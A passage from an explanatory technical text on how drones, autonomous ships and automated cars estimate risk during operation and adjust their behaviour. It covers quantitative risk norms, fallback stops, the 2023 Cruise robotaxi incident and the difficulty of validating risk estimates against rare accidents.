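If a fire alarm sends everyone from the building onto the lawn, the expected number of casualties per crash rises to 0.54, although nothing about the drone has changed. If the probability of a crash is 1 in 1,000 per flight, that is about 5 casualties in 10,000 such flights.

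Ancel and colleagues tested their framework on a simulated flight of an eight-rotor drone over a NASA site. After about 200 s the battery weakened, and the estimated crash probability rose to 80% for around a minute. The expected number of casualties in a crash stayed below 0.1, so the risk rating remained low. After 581 s a second battery fault raised the estimated crash probability to 85%. Strong wind moved the predicted impact area towards people outdoors, which raised the expected number of casualties above 0.8 and the risk rating to high.

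The simulation shows that the parts work together, but the risk table can rank flights in the wrong order of risk. It treats anything below 0.1 expected casualties as minimal harm, however probable the crash. A drone with an 85% crash probability and 0.09 expected casualties would count as low risk. A drone with a 0.5% crash probability, 0.5 expected casualties and high impact energy would count as high risk, although its expected harm is about 30 times smaller. Multiplying the crash probability by the expected casualties would avoid this error, but only if both figures were reliable.

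The failure probabilities were especially uncertain, and Ancel and colleagues filled their demonstration network with arbitrary values. They rejected failure rates from crewed aircraft because those aircraft have far more backup systems, and they had too few records of drone accidents to validate the estimates. Live health data can show that a battery is failing, but calibrating the probability of a crash still requires knowing how often drones with such batteries crash.

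Drone risk assessments now have better information about people on the ground. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) notes that earlier studies counted people where they live, although many are elsewhere during the day. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace*, used data on where people in Seoul were at different times. During the day, the areas too risky to fly over clustered around shops and offices. A drone that relied on residential figures could plan a route over a crowded business district because few people live there.

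By 2024, NASA had developed the framework into a pre-flight checking tool that runs on a public web server. An onboard version estimates failure probabilities from the aircraft's condition during flight. *Risk Assessment of Obstacle Collision for UAVs under off-nominal conditions* extends the idea to collisions with obstacles. It uses a motion model to calculate how far wind gusts push a drone off course, and applies the model to recorded flights of an eight-rotor drone with simulated obstacles and wind.

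A drone has to act on its risk estimate before it loses power. If it fell from 100 m, it would reach the ground in about 4.5 s without air resistance, which leaves almost no time to change where it crashes. While it can still fly, it can avoid a crowd or return to base.

### Ships and factors beyond motion

In supervisory risk control, a ship's control system combines risk estimates with other goals to choose how to operate the ship. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to build the necessary risk model. The method begins with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. A control action can be unsafe because it is wrong, missing or mistimed, or because it lasts too long or ends too soon.

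In their example, the accident is a collision and the hazard is the ship's failure to keep a safe distance. One unsafe action is a change of route that brings the ship too close to an obstacle. The analysts list seven scenarios in which this could happen. In one, the system misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and predicts that it will give way. Poor visibility, an unreliable classifier and certain kinds of obstacle make this more likely.

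The analysis supplies the structure of a Bayesian network. The causes become its inputs, the scenarios become intermediate nodes, and the unsafe action becomes a node that leads to the hazard. The mistaken iceberg leads to the unsafe action indirectly, by affecting the prediction of what the obstacle will do. A wrong prediction then leads to the unsafe route.

The example has 17 input factors. Seven describe motion or geometry, counting how well both ships can manoeuvre and whether they meet head-on. The other ten, which include the weather, the signals from the other ship, its technical condition and the reliability of the sensors, have no equation of motion.

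Utne and colleagues didn't fill in the network's probabilities or validate it. Filling them in would take considerable work. In the network, the unsafe route has five direct causes, each with two or three possible states, so it needs a probability for each of 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162 combinations. Autonomous ships have too little operating history to supply these probabilities, so most would have to come from experts.

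### Choosing how to run the ship

*Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), a doctoral thesis, explains that existing control systems are good at reducing costs but often can't assess safety. The controller in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) accounts for both cost and safety when it chooses which engines to run, how to control the ship and how fast to go.

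Suppose a ship can run on one engine for €200 an hour or on two for €300. The probability of losing all power within an hour is 1 in 10,000 with one engine and 1 in 1,000,000 with two. In open water, a crew or a repair system can usually restore power in time, so only 1 failure in 100 ends with the ship aground. In a narrow strait it is 1 in 2. If a grounding costs €10 million, the expected costs per hour are:

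| | Running cost | Expected accident cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water, one engine | €200 | €10 | €210 |
| Open water, two engines | €300 | €0.10 | €300.10 |
| Strait, one engine | €200 | €500 | €700 |
| Strait, two engines | €300 | €5 | €305 |

The controller should start the second engine before the ship enters the strait and can switch it off afterwards. A rule set at design time for the worst case would require both engines for the whole voyage. Comparing these approaches depends on putting a price on accidents, which is especially contentious if people could die.

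*Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues, 2023) compared a risk-based controller with a crewed ship using data from two coastal routes. Their speeds and manoeuvres were similar, which suggests that the controller isn't unreasonably cautious. The comparison can't show that the controller prevents accidents, because crewed ships seldom have them.

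### A simulated approach to Kristiansund

A ship's path planner can also use the risk estimate. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) simulated a vessel the size of a 36 m research ship entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund at 3 m/s. The planner builds a tree of possible paths and uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability and severity of a collision and of a grounding at points along each branch. The network's inputs are the depth, distance to shore, traffic and movements of other ships.

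The severity weights are 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so one catastrophic outcome counts as much as four critical ones. For each kind of accident, the planner calculates the average weight and divides it by 256. It then combines the collision score c and the grounding score g:

risk index = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − g).

If c is 0.08 and g is 0.05, the index is 0.126, which the planner accepts because it is below the limit of 0.15. If c rises to 0.12, the index is 0.164 and the planner rejects that branch. The planner applies the limit to the highest index along the branch, because an average could hide a short dangerous stretch. Among the accepted paths, it looks for one that balances distance, accumulated risk and sharp turns.

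Gezer and colleagues haven't calibrated the network to accident data, and they use its output only to compare places and courses. The limit of 0.15 therefore can't establish that a voyage is acceptably safe. Taken literally, it would allow a 15% probability of a catastrophic outcome, such as a death or the loss of the ship. The network does require far fewer judgements than estimating 162 probabilities separately. Experts give each cause a weight and state how uncertain its influence is, and a formula generates the table of probabilities.

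Three successive plans from one simulated approach show the route changing as another vessel moves through the area. The planner assumes that other ships keep their course and speed during each planning period, and if there are several, the network considers only the one that will pass closest. It would therefore consider a ship passing at 20 m in 110 s and ignore one passing at 30 m in 15 s, although the second leaves much less time to react. The simulation also leaves out the real vessel's dynamics and assumes it can stop and turn on the spot.

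Computing time limits how finely the planner can search. The number of risk calculations grows with the square of the number of points in the tree. If a search needs 60,000 calculations and has to finish in a minute, each can take at most 1 ms. Doubling the number of points would leave 0.25 ms for each.

Norwegian SciTech News describes two ongoing projects with industry on such systems, one on autonomous ships with the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime and the classification society DNV, and another on drones and underwater robots.

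### How the three machines compare

| | Industrial robot | Drone | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Tenths of a second | Often minutes before a failure, seconds afterwards | Often minutes |
| Main data | Distance to people, tested stopping time | Aircraft condition, wind, population | Charts, traffic, weather, equipment condition |
| Use of motion equations | Nearly the whole calculation | Predicting where the drone lands | Predicting encounters and drift |
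| Least certain input | How people will move | Probability of failure | Probabilities supplied by experts |

Of the three, ships have the most in common with AI agents that work in software. A ship's control system often has time to assess a whole plan before carrying it out, and it has to account for unreliable information and misunderstood intentions. STPA can organise these factors without a physics model because it starts from control actions and the ways they can go wrong. It doesn't supply probabilities, which for autonomous ships still come largely from expert judgement.

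## Changing behaviour in response to the estimate

A risk estimate makes a machine safer only if it changes how the machine behaves. An automated car can slow down, leave a larger gap, give its planner stricter limits, switch off a function such as lane changing, or stop driving. These responses differ in how much risk they remove, how long they take and what new dangers they create. To choose among them, the car also needs a limit on acceptable risk, which people have to set.

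### What slowing down achieves

Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s², about half of what it could normally manage on a dry road. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, point out that this is a hazard for a human driver, who expects more from the brakes. An automated car that detects the fault can adjust its driving so that it rarely needs to brake harder than that.

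The braking distance is v²/(2b) for speed v and braking rate b. At 20 m/s it is 400/8 = 50 m, and at 15 m/s it is 225/8, or about 28 m. Kinetic energy also depends on the square of the speed, so it falls by 44%. With intact brakes the car would need 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so slowing to 15 m/s almost makes up for the fault. It adds 17 seconds per kilometre. The numbers in this and the other worked examples are invented unless a source is given.

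The car also has to start slowing down well before it reaches the dangerous place, because braking from 20 to 15 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 2.5 s and 44 m.

| Response | What it improves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Braking distance and severity | Drivers behind come too close or overtake |
| Widen the gap | Time to react to the car in front | Other cars move into the gap |
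| Change the planner's parameters | All later paths | A wrong estimate makes the limits too lenient |
| Restrict a function, such as lane changing | Exposure to one kind of manoeuvre | The car gets stuck behind an obstacle |
| Make a controlled stop | Ends the danger from the car's own driving | The stationary car becomes an obstacle |

Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, models such responses as moves between risk states. Events like bad weather or a sensor fault move the car to a state of higher risk, and mitigations move it back. A safe state is any state whose risk is below a set budget, so a moving car can be safe. Gleirscher's example combines ten causes of danger, which produce 7,128 possible states and 51,984 transitions between them. Counting only the direct ways into a dangerous state still leaves 112 states and 372 transitions. Engineers can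 hardly write a separate response for every combination, so they need mitigations that work for whole groups of states.

### Thresholds and switching back

Each response needs its own threshold, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Motro and colleagues derived the threshold for an alarm from the harm caused by false alarms and missed collisions, and the same reasoning applies to other responses. Slowing down unnecessarily delays the car by a few seconds, so it can slow down at a low estimated risk. Unnecessary emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, so it requires stronger evidence.

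A single threshold can make the car switch back and forth between two speeds. Suppose the limit on the probability of a collision is 1%, and the estimate is 1.2% at 20 m/s and 0.5% at 15 m/s. The car slows down because the estimate is above the limit, then speeds up again because it is below the limit, and repeats this even though nothing else on the road has changed. To avoid this, the car should estimate the risk at 20 m/s before it returns to that speed, instead of relying on the estimate for its current speed.

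Random error causes the same problem. If the true probability stays at 1% and the car calculates each estimate from 1,000 random futures, the estimates will fall on both sides of the limit. At ten estimates a second, the car could change modes several times a second. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. The car might slow down at 1% but speed up only below 0.4%. If the true probability is still 1%, about one estimate in 100 will fall below 0.4% by chance, which happens roughly every ten seconds. The car should therefore wait until the estimate has stayed low for a second or two before speeding up, although this means it drives slowly for a little longer than necessary.

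### How much risk is acceptable

Salem and colleagues criticised ISO 26262 for not specifying an acceptable level of risk. One way to set that level is to compare the automated car with vehicles already on the road. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two principles for doing this. Positive risk balance requires fewer injuries and deaths than with a state-of-the-art car driven by a human. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares a new system's safety and performance with those of existing systems. Both principles are easy to explain to the public, but they compare totals, so they don't determine how fast a car may pass a bus stop.

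The quantitative risk norm of Warg and colleagues is more detailed. It divides undesirable outcomes into consequence classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and gives each class a maximum frequency. The classes can also include outcomes without injuries, such as dented bodywork or another driver having to brake hard.

Engineers then list the types of incident that could lead to these outcomes. One type might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, and another the same collision at 10 to 70 km/h. For each consequence class, the following must hold:

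sum over all incident types of (frequency of the incident × share with this consequence) < maximum frequency of the class.

Suppose the norm allows two moderate injuries per million hours. Slow collisions happen six times per million hours and cause a moderate injury in 30% of cases, which adds 1.8 injuries. Faster collisions happen 0.5 times per million hours and cause a moderate injury in 60% of cases, which adds 0.3. The total is 2.1, so the car exceeds the norm. If the engineers reduced slow collisions to 5.5 per million hours, the total would fall to 1.95 and the car would meet the norm.

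Each incident type becomes a safety goal with a maximum frequency. Warg and colleagues see completeness as the main advantage. Nobody can list every situation a car might meet, but engineers can define incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one. The norm also stays the same when the situation changes. ISO 26262 requires engineers to estimate how often a car will be in a dangerous situation, although an automated car's own decisions affect this. Under the norm, avoiding such situations is one way to meet the goal.

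Meeting every total does not guarantee a fair result. Warg and colleagues warn that a car could stay within its limit on deaths even if all the victims were children, which could happen if children were harder to avoid than adults. They expect controversy over any document that states how many people a car may kill per hour of driving, but answer that existing standards also contain such limits, only less openly. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what the numbers should be. They leave that to society, with the state of the art as a minimum.

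### From a norm to a speed limit

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows how a norm can restrict a car's speed. The norm sets a minimum average time between collisions with pedestrians, which depends on the impact speed. The paper assumes that on urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h, a pedestrian appears in the road once every 10,000 hours of driving. Dividing those 10,000 hours by the required time between collisions gives the highest acceptable probability of a collision per pedestrian.

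| Impact speed | Minimum time between collisions | Highest probability per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 10% |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1% |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours | 0.1% |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours | 0.01% |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 0.001% |

In Krook and colleagues' example, a car driving at 60 km/h on such a road has a 5% probability of hitting the pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h. That is one such collision every 200,000 hours, five times as many as the norm permits, so the car has to drive more slowly. On urban roads with a speed of 30 km/h, they assume a pedestrian every 100 hours, and the acceptable probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. On motorways at 70 km/h, they assume one every 10 million hours, and the car would meet this particular limit even if it hit every pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h.

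No car will come close to driving for a billion hours, but a fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would reach that total in 2.7 years.

Krook and colleagues also use the norm to connect worst-case proofs with probabilities. A proof might establish that the car never hits a pedestrian as long as its sensors, planner and brakes work within stated tolerances. A collision then requires at least one of them to be outside its tolerance. If the probability of this is 0.7% for the sensors, 0.1% for the planner and 0.2% for the brakes, the probability of a collision is at most 1%, even if they tend to fail together. But the proof also assumes a top speed for pedestrians, for which Krook and colleagues provide no evidence.

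### Comparing the estimate with the norm during the drive

These calculations use fixed figures for each kind of road. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, move the comparison into the drive itself:

1. The car uses its sensors and stored statistics to estimate how likely dangerous events are here, including ones it can't see coming, such as a pedestrian hidden by a parked van.
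2. It takes a proposed speed and a planned evasive response, such as braking at a certain rate, and calculates how likely each event is to end in each kind of harm.
3. It compares the resulting frequencies with the norm.
4. If any frequency is too high, it changes the speed or the evasive response and repeats the calculation until it finds a combination that meets the norm.

In one case study, a pedestrian steps into the road while another vehicle is close behind the car. Braking harder protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely. Suppose a pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 hours, and the norm permits one collision with a pedestrian per million hours and one rear-end collision per 100,000 hours.

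| Speed and braking | Pedestrian collision | Rear-end collision | Meets the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, hard | 0.1% of cases, every 1,000,000 h | 2% of cases, every 50,000 h | Only with nobody behind |
| 50 km/h, moderate | 1% of cases, every 100,000 h | 0.2% of cases, every 500,000 h | No |
| 40 km/h, moderate | 0.1% of cases, every 1,000,000 h | 0.2% of cases, every 500,000 h | Yes |

When another vehicle is following, the car has to slow to 40 km/h before any pedestrian appears. If that vehicle turns onto another road, the car may return to 50 km/h because it can now brake hard without being hit from behind. A criticality metric based only on the road ahead would not account for this difference in speed.

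*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and tests it in simulation on the same two kinds of collision. It reports that limits for several levels of injury make the car safer. This is still a small test, because the method is meant to cover every kind of accident. According to *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren), researchers still need to extend the method to all relevant accidents and show that it works for a complete driving system. They also need a simplified model that is fast enough to use on the road, and sensor software that reliably reports its own uncertainty.

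A fleet can also meet its overall risk limit while posing a high risk in one place. If cars spend 1% of their time near schools and cause almost no collisions elsewhere, they could have 100 times the permitted collision rate near schools and still meet the limit on average. Gyllenhammar and colleagues say their approach can include separate limits for particular situations, which would prevent this.

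### Changing the safe distance

A monitor can change the parameters of an existing safety rule instead of recalculating everything. Schneider and colleagues propose this for the safe following distance in RSS but report no test. In the earlier example with both cars at 20 m/s, this distance increases from 56.5 to 76.7 m if a wet road reduces guaranteed braking to 3 m/s².

A car following at 56.5 m is suddenly 20 m too close. If it slows to 18 m/s, the safe distance falls to 60.7 m and the gap grows by 2 m every second, so the distance is safe again about two seconds after the car reaches the lower speed. Until then the car has no guarantee of safety, so the monitor should change the parameter when rain begins or is likely, before the road becomes slippery.

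The evidence a monitor needs depends on which parameter it changes. Reliable measurements of the car's own response time and brakes can justify a shorter distance. Assuming that the vehicle in front will brake more gently would require specific evidence, for instance that it is a heavily loaded truck, because the assumption depends on somebody else's behaviour.

### Guarantees agreed in advance

A machine that works with others often needs information about them that it can't measure. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, let each machine report what it can guarantee and under which conditions. Safety experts or an independent body check the whole safety argument at design time, as they would for an ordinary certificate. During operation, the machines only check which conditions hold.

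Schneider and colleagues explain ConSerts using the example of a tractor pulling a round baler, a machine that presses hay or straw into bales. The baler can take over the tractor's speed and steering, perhaps using a sensor from a third company that scans the row of hay ahead. The baler's manufacturer doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use or how reliable that tractor is.

The manufacturer starts with the hazards of the whole combination, such as the tractor accelerating or steering when it shouldn't. It deals with causes inside the baler by the usual methods and turns causes outside the baler into demands on the other machines. A certificate might contain these three variants:

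- If the tractor guarantees to stop within one second of losing the baler's signal, and the scanner guarantees an error below 10 cm, the baler may drive at up to 15 km/h.
- If only the tractor's guarantee holds, the baler may drive at up to 8 km/h.
- If the tractor's guarantee doesn't hold, the driver has to steer and set the speed.

When the farmer connects the machines, the tractor and scanner work out their own guarantees and pass them to the baling application, which selects the variant. If the scanner later withdraws its guarantee because dust covers it, the application lowers the maximum speed to 8 km/h. A combination of safe machines isn't necessarily safe, so one system has to take responsibility for the combination. In this example, the baling application, and therefore its manufacturer, is responsible.

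The check during operation only evaluates whether conditions are true or false, so engineers can build it to the same standard as other safety functions. This is a considerable advantage over a neural network that estimates risk. But the certificate covers only the variants its authors foresaw, and a scanner with an error of 11 cm counts the same as one that has failed. Schneider and colleagues suggest that later versions could use probabilities.

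### When stopping is the fallback

If nothing else reduces the risk enough, an automated vehicle moves to a minimal risk condition, which is usually a controlled stop. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

A stationary car can cause a rear-end collision, block an ambulance or leave its passengers in a tunnel. The half-blind delivery car in the first chapter was safer driving slowly to its depot than stopping in its lane at five in the morning. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues therefore argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different faults in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021). A car that has lost one of several sensors might drive to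 the next car park at reduced speed. If it had fewer sensors left, it might pull onto the hard shoulder. It would stop in its lane only if it could no longer steer reliably.

UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, includes such a fallback. When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car travels 250 m during the ten-second wait and the stop, so the system has to detect most problems well ahead. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must choose its fallback itself.

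### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with the authorities and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Quinn Emanuel was not a complete outsider. As Smith (2024) points out, its clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from the two reports, with times relative to the taxi's impact:

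- **7.9 s before:** The woman steps onto a crossing beyond the junction, against a red pedestrian signal. The taxi predicts that she will leave its lane in time and keeps accelerating.
- **4.7 s before:** Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the next lane, in front of a car with a human driver.
- **2.9 s before:** That car hits her at 35 km/h.
- **0.8 s before:** She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it. The taxi is travelling at 30 km/h and doesn't send a braking command for another half second.
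- **Impact:** The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel runs over her.
- **1.8 s after:** The taxi comes to a stop. About a twentieth of a second later it starts to pull over, with the woman underneath.
- **8.8 s after:** It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise's summary of the findings describes the taxi's collision with her as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's own analysis that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented it. A rough calculation supports this. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 4.3 m to stop. That leaves just over a quarter of a second to react, which a computer might manage but few people could.

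Almost five seconds before the taxi's own impact, its predictions for the woman and the other car were already consistent with a collision between them. The software didn't account for possible collisions between other road users, so the prediction had no effect on the taxi's driving.

The taxi pulled over because it wrongly classified the impact as a collision with its side. In that case, its software was designed to move to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. A monitor that detected a spinning wheel eventually stopped the taxi. Without it, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

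The software treated the most likely diagnosis as certain. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until a remote operator has looked at the camera images. The taxi should then stay where it is if the probability that somebody is underneath exceeds 0.1%. The taxi had just lost track of a pedestrian directly in front of it and then hit something, so the probability was surely higher. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's approval to move. Operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving by then.

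California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told the department about the dragging when they met the morning after it happened. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had planned to show the officials a video rather than describe what happened. Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in November.

Waiting for a remote operator can fail too. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco, and driverless taxis from Waymo stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late. Each request was sensible for a single car, but a fallback that depends on people has to allow for many requests at the same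 time.

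## Testing whether the estimate can be trusted

A car that slows or stops because of a risk estimate is safer only if the estimate is roughly right. A single drive can't show whether it is. If the car estimates a 1% probability of a collision and nothing happens, the true probability could have been 1%, far lower, or ten times as high. Engineers have to compare many estimates with what actually happened, but the accidents they need for this comparison are rare.

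### Calibration, missed dangers and warning time

Estimates are well calibrated if they match the frequencies engineers later observe. Suppose a car has been in 10,000 situations for which it estimated a 1% probability of a collision. If the estimates were right, about 100 of these situations should have ended in a collision, give or take 10. If 300 did, the estimates were too low by a factor of three. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are invented unless a source is given.)

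Errors can cancel out in such a comparison. The 100 collisions might consist of 10 in 5,000 daytime situations and 90 in 5,000 at night. The 1% estimate would then be five times too high by day and a little over half the true figure at night. A monitor that always reported the average accident rate would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it could never warn of anything. Engineers therefore also count missed dangers and false alarms.

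False alarms are easier to count than missed dangers because they appear in the car's own records. If the monitor failed to detect a cyclist, the records look the same as those from an uneventful drive. To find missed dangers, engineers need an independent source, such as a second sensor or people who review the video.

An alarm also has to come early enough for the vehicle to respond. A car that drives at 20 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 46 m to stop, so the alarm must come at least 2.3 s before the car would reach the obstacle at constant speed. If it comes only 1.5 s before, the car still hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. A fair test counts this as a missed chance to stop, even though the monitor detected the danger. A detection rate means little without a warning time, because a monitor might detect 99% of dangers one second ahead but only 80% of them 2.3 s ahead.

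### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million situations, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are right, or about one in 100.

Such a monitor can still be useful for mild responses. An alarm that is right 1% of the time can justify slowing down, because 1% is well above the 0.1% threshold from the earlier example, in which a missed collision was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It can't justify emergency braking if a missed collision is only 10 times as bad as braking hard for nothing, because the threshold in that case was about 9%.

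Catching the last 1% of dangers would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%. Adding a second monitor of the same quality would help even more. If the car acted only when both monitors gave an alarm, about half of these joint alarms would be correct, but the car would miss 2% of dangers instead of 1%. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the same shadow can cause both to err.

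### Too few accidents

If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, a fleet therefore has to drive about three million hours without an accident. If one accident happens, it needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a related result about a car that has an accident with probability p in each independent sample, for example in each hour, where p is below 0.1. If testers observe 1/p samples, the probability that they see no accident is

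(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%.

The proof raises both sides of the inequality 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p) to the power 1/p. For small p, the true probability of an accident-free record is about 37%. A perfect car would produce the same record, so no fixed test based on these samples can distinguish the two cars when the record is accident-free.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident for human drivers in the United States at one in a million per hour, or one per 30 million miles at 30 mph. Testing against a target 1,000 times stricter takes 30 billion miles of driving, or 90 billion for 95% confidence. They add that the count has to restart whenever the planning software changes, because a single changed line might introduce a new failure.

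Testing in a simulator doesn't remove the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving program may be inaccurate for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that reproduces one program's accident rate exactly. A new program might, once in 100 million cases, make an odd movement that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their reaction.

High risk estimates can be checked with far less data than low ones. If a car estimates a 10% chance of an accident in each of 1,000 situations, about 100 should end in an accident, and a large error would show quickly. The simulated car in the *ReSonAte* experiment crashed often enough for this comparison, but a car fit for public roads crashes too rarely.

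### Hard braking and crashes

Researchers therefore look for more frequent events that they could measure instead of accidents. One candidate is the number of times a safety driver has to take over from an automated car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt its value, because a car tested on quiet roads might never need help. They also expect near-accidents to be unreliable predictors of accidents in rare, difficult cases.

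*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) examined another candidate, hard braking. The study used September 2025 braking data from vehicles using Google's Android Auto, and ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. Most of the researchers work at Google, which also supplied the braking data.

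The regression model accounts for traffic, segment length, road type, ramps and the number of lanes. The crash rate is proportional to the hard-braking rate raised to a power, which is 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a segment with twice the hard-braking rate has a crash rate 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. By comparison, California segments with a ramp have a crash rate 3.5 times as high as segments without one.

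Both effects are statistically significant, but with so many segments even a tiny effect can be significant. Before the rates were adjusted for road features, crash rates rose steadily with hard braking in both states, so hard braking helps to find dangerous roads if little else is known about them. In California, it adds little once the road layout is known.

The study compares hard braking with crashes by location. Its braking data are more recent than the crashes, so the relationship can reflect only things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. The study therefore can't show whether a particular driver who braked hard came close to a crash.

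### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates events more extreme than any in the data. For traffic, researchers take the lowest time to collision from each encounter, fit a curve to these values, and read off the probability that the time would reach zero, which means a crash. If m is the typical lowest value, σ its spread and ξ the shape of the curve's tail, the probability is

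P = 1 − exp(−(1 + ξm/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

With a negative ξ, the curve has an end point, and P is zero if the end point comes before a crash. Suppose m is 1.6 s and σ is 0.5 s:

| Shape ξ | Probability of a crash per encounter |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.1% |
| −0.2 | 0.6% |
| −0.3 | 0.002% |
| −0.32 or lower | 0 |

A small change in the shape changes the answer greatly, and the shape is the hardest of the three values to estimate. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (crash occurrence risk), Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied the method to 28 intersections and road sections along one boulevard in Miami, using recordings from automated cars. For encounters between vehicles at intersections, they estimated a shape of −0.68, with a 95% range from −1.31 to −0.31.

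The model was fitted to 70% of the encounters and tested on the rest. The test measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen severe near miss above a randomly chosen milder one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For encounters between vehicles, the AUC was 0.89 on road sections and 0.82 at intersections. For vehicles that came close to a kerb or median, it was 0.79 on road sections and 0.75 at intersections.

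These good figures come from a test that compares near misses with other near misses. Anis and colleagues could not use crashes because local records did not locate them precisely enough. The model's inputs include the distance and relative speed at the moment when the time to collision was lowest, and these two numbers nearly determine that lowest time. Because that moment can be identified only afterward, the test applies to recorded encounters, although the method is meant for real-time use. The model was also miscalibrated, predicting too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones.

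### Ranking completed trajectories

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, compared several measures with actual collisions, though simulated ones. Their own measure, FutureRisk, gives a completed four-second trajectory a score between 0 and 1. It starts from a physical estimate of how much time the car needs for safety:

safety time = reaction time + closing speed / available braking + an allowance for uncertainty.

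With a reaction time of 1 s, a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking of 5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.5 s, the typical safety time is 3.5 s. A neural network can adjust this value to suit the scene, but can at most halve or double it. FutureRisk then combines the safety time with a learned estimate of when a collision or sharp evasive manoeuvre will happen, and applies a final learned correction, also limited in size, to get the score.

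Luo and colleagues trained FutureRisk on 4,967 trajectories and tested it on 1,656 others. They also checked how well each measure ranked 6,630 collision-free trajectories by how hard somebody had to brake or swerve. The second column gives the rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | AUC for collisions | Correlation with evasive action |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.276 |
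| Two-dimensional TTC, predicted | 0.685 | 0.274 |
| PET | 0.667 | −0.093 |
| TTC from the actual later movements | 0.646 | 0.006 |
| RSS | 0.529 | 0.363 |

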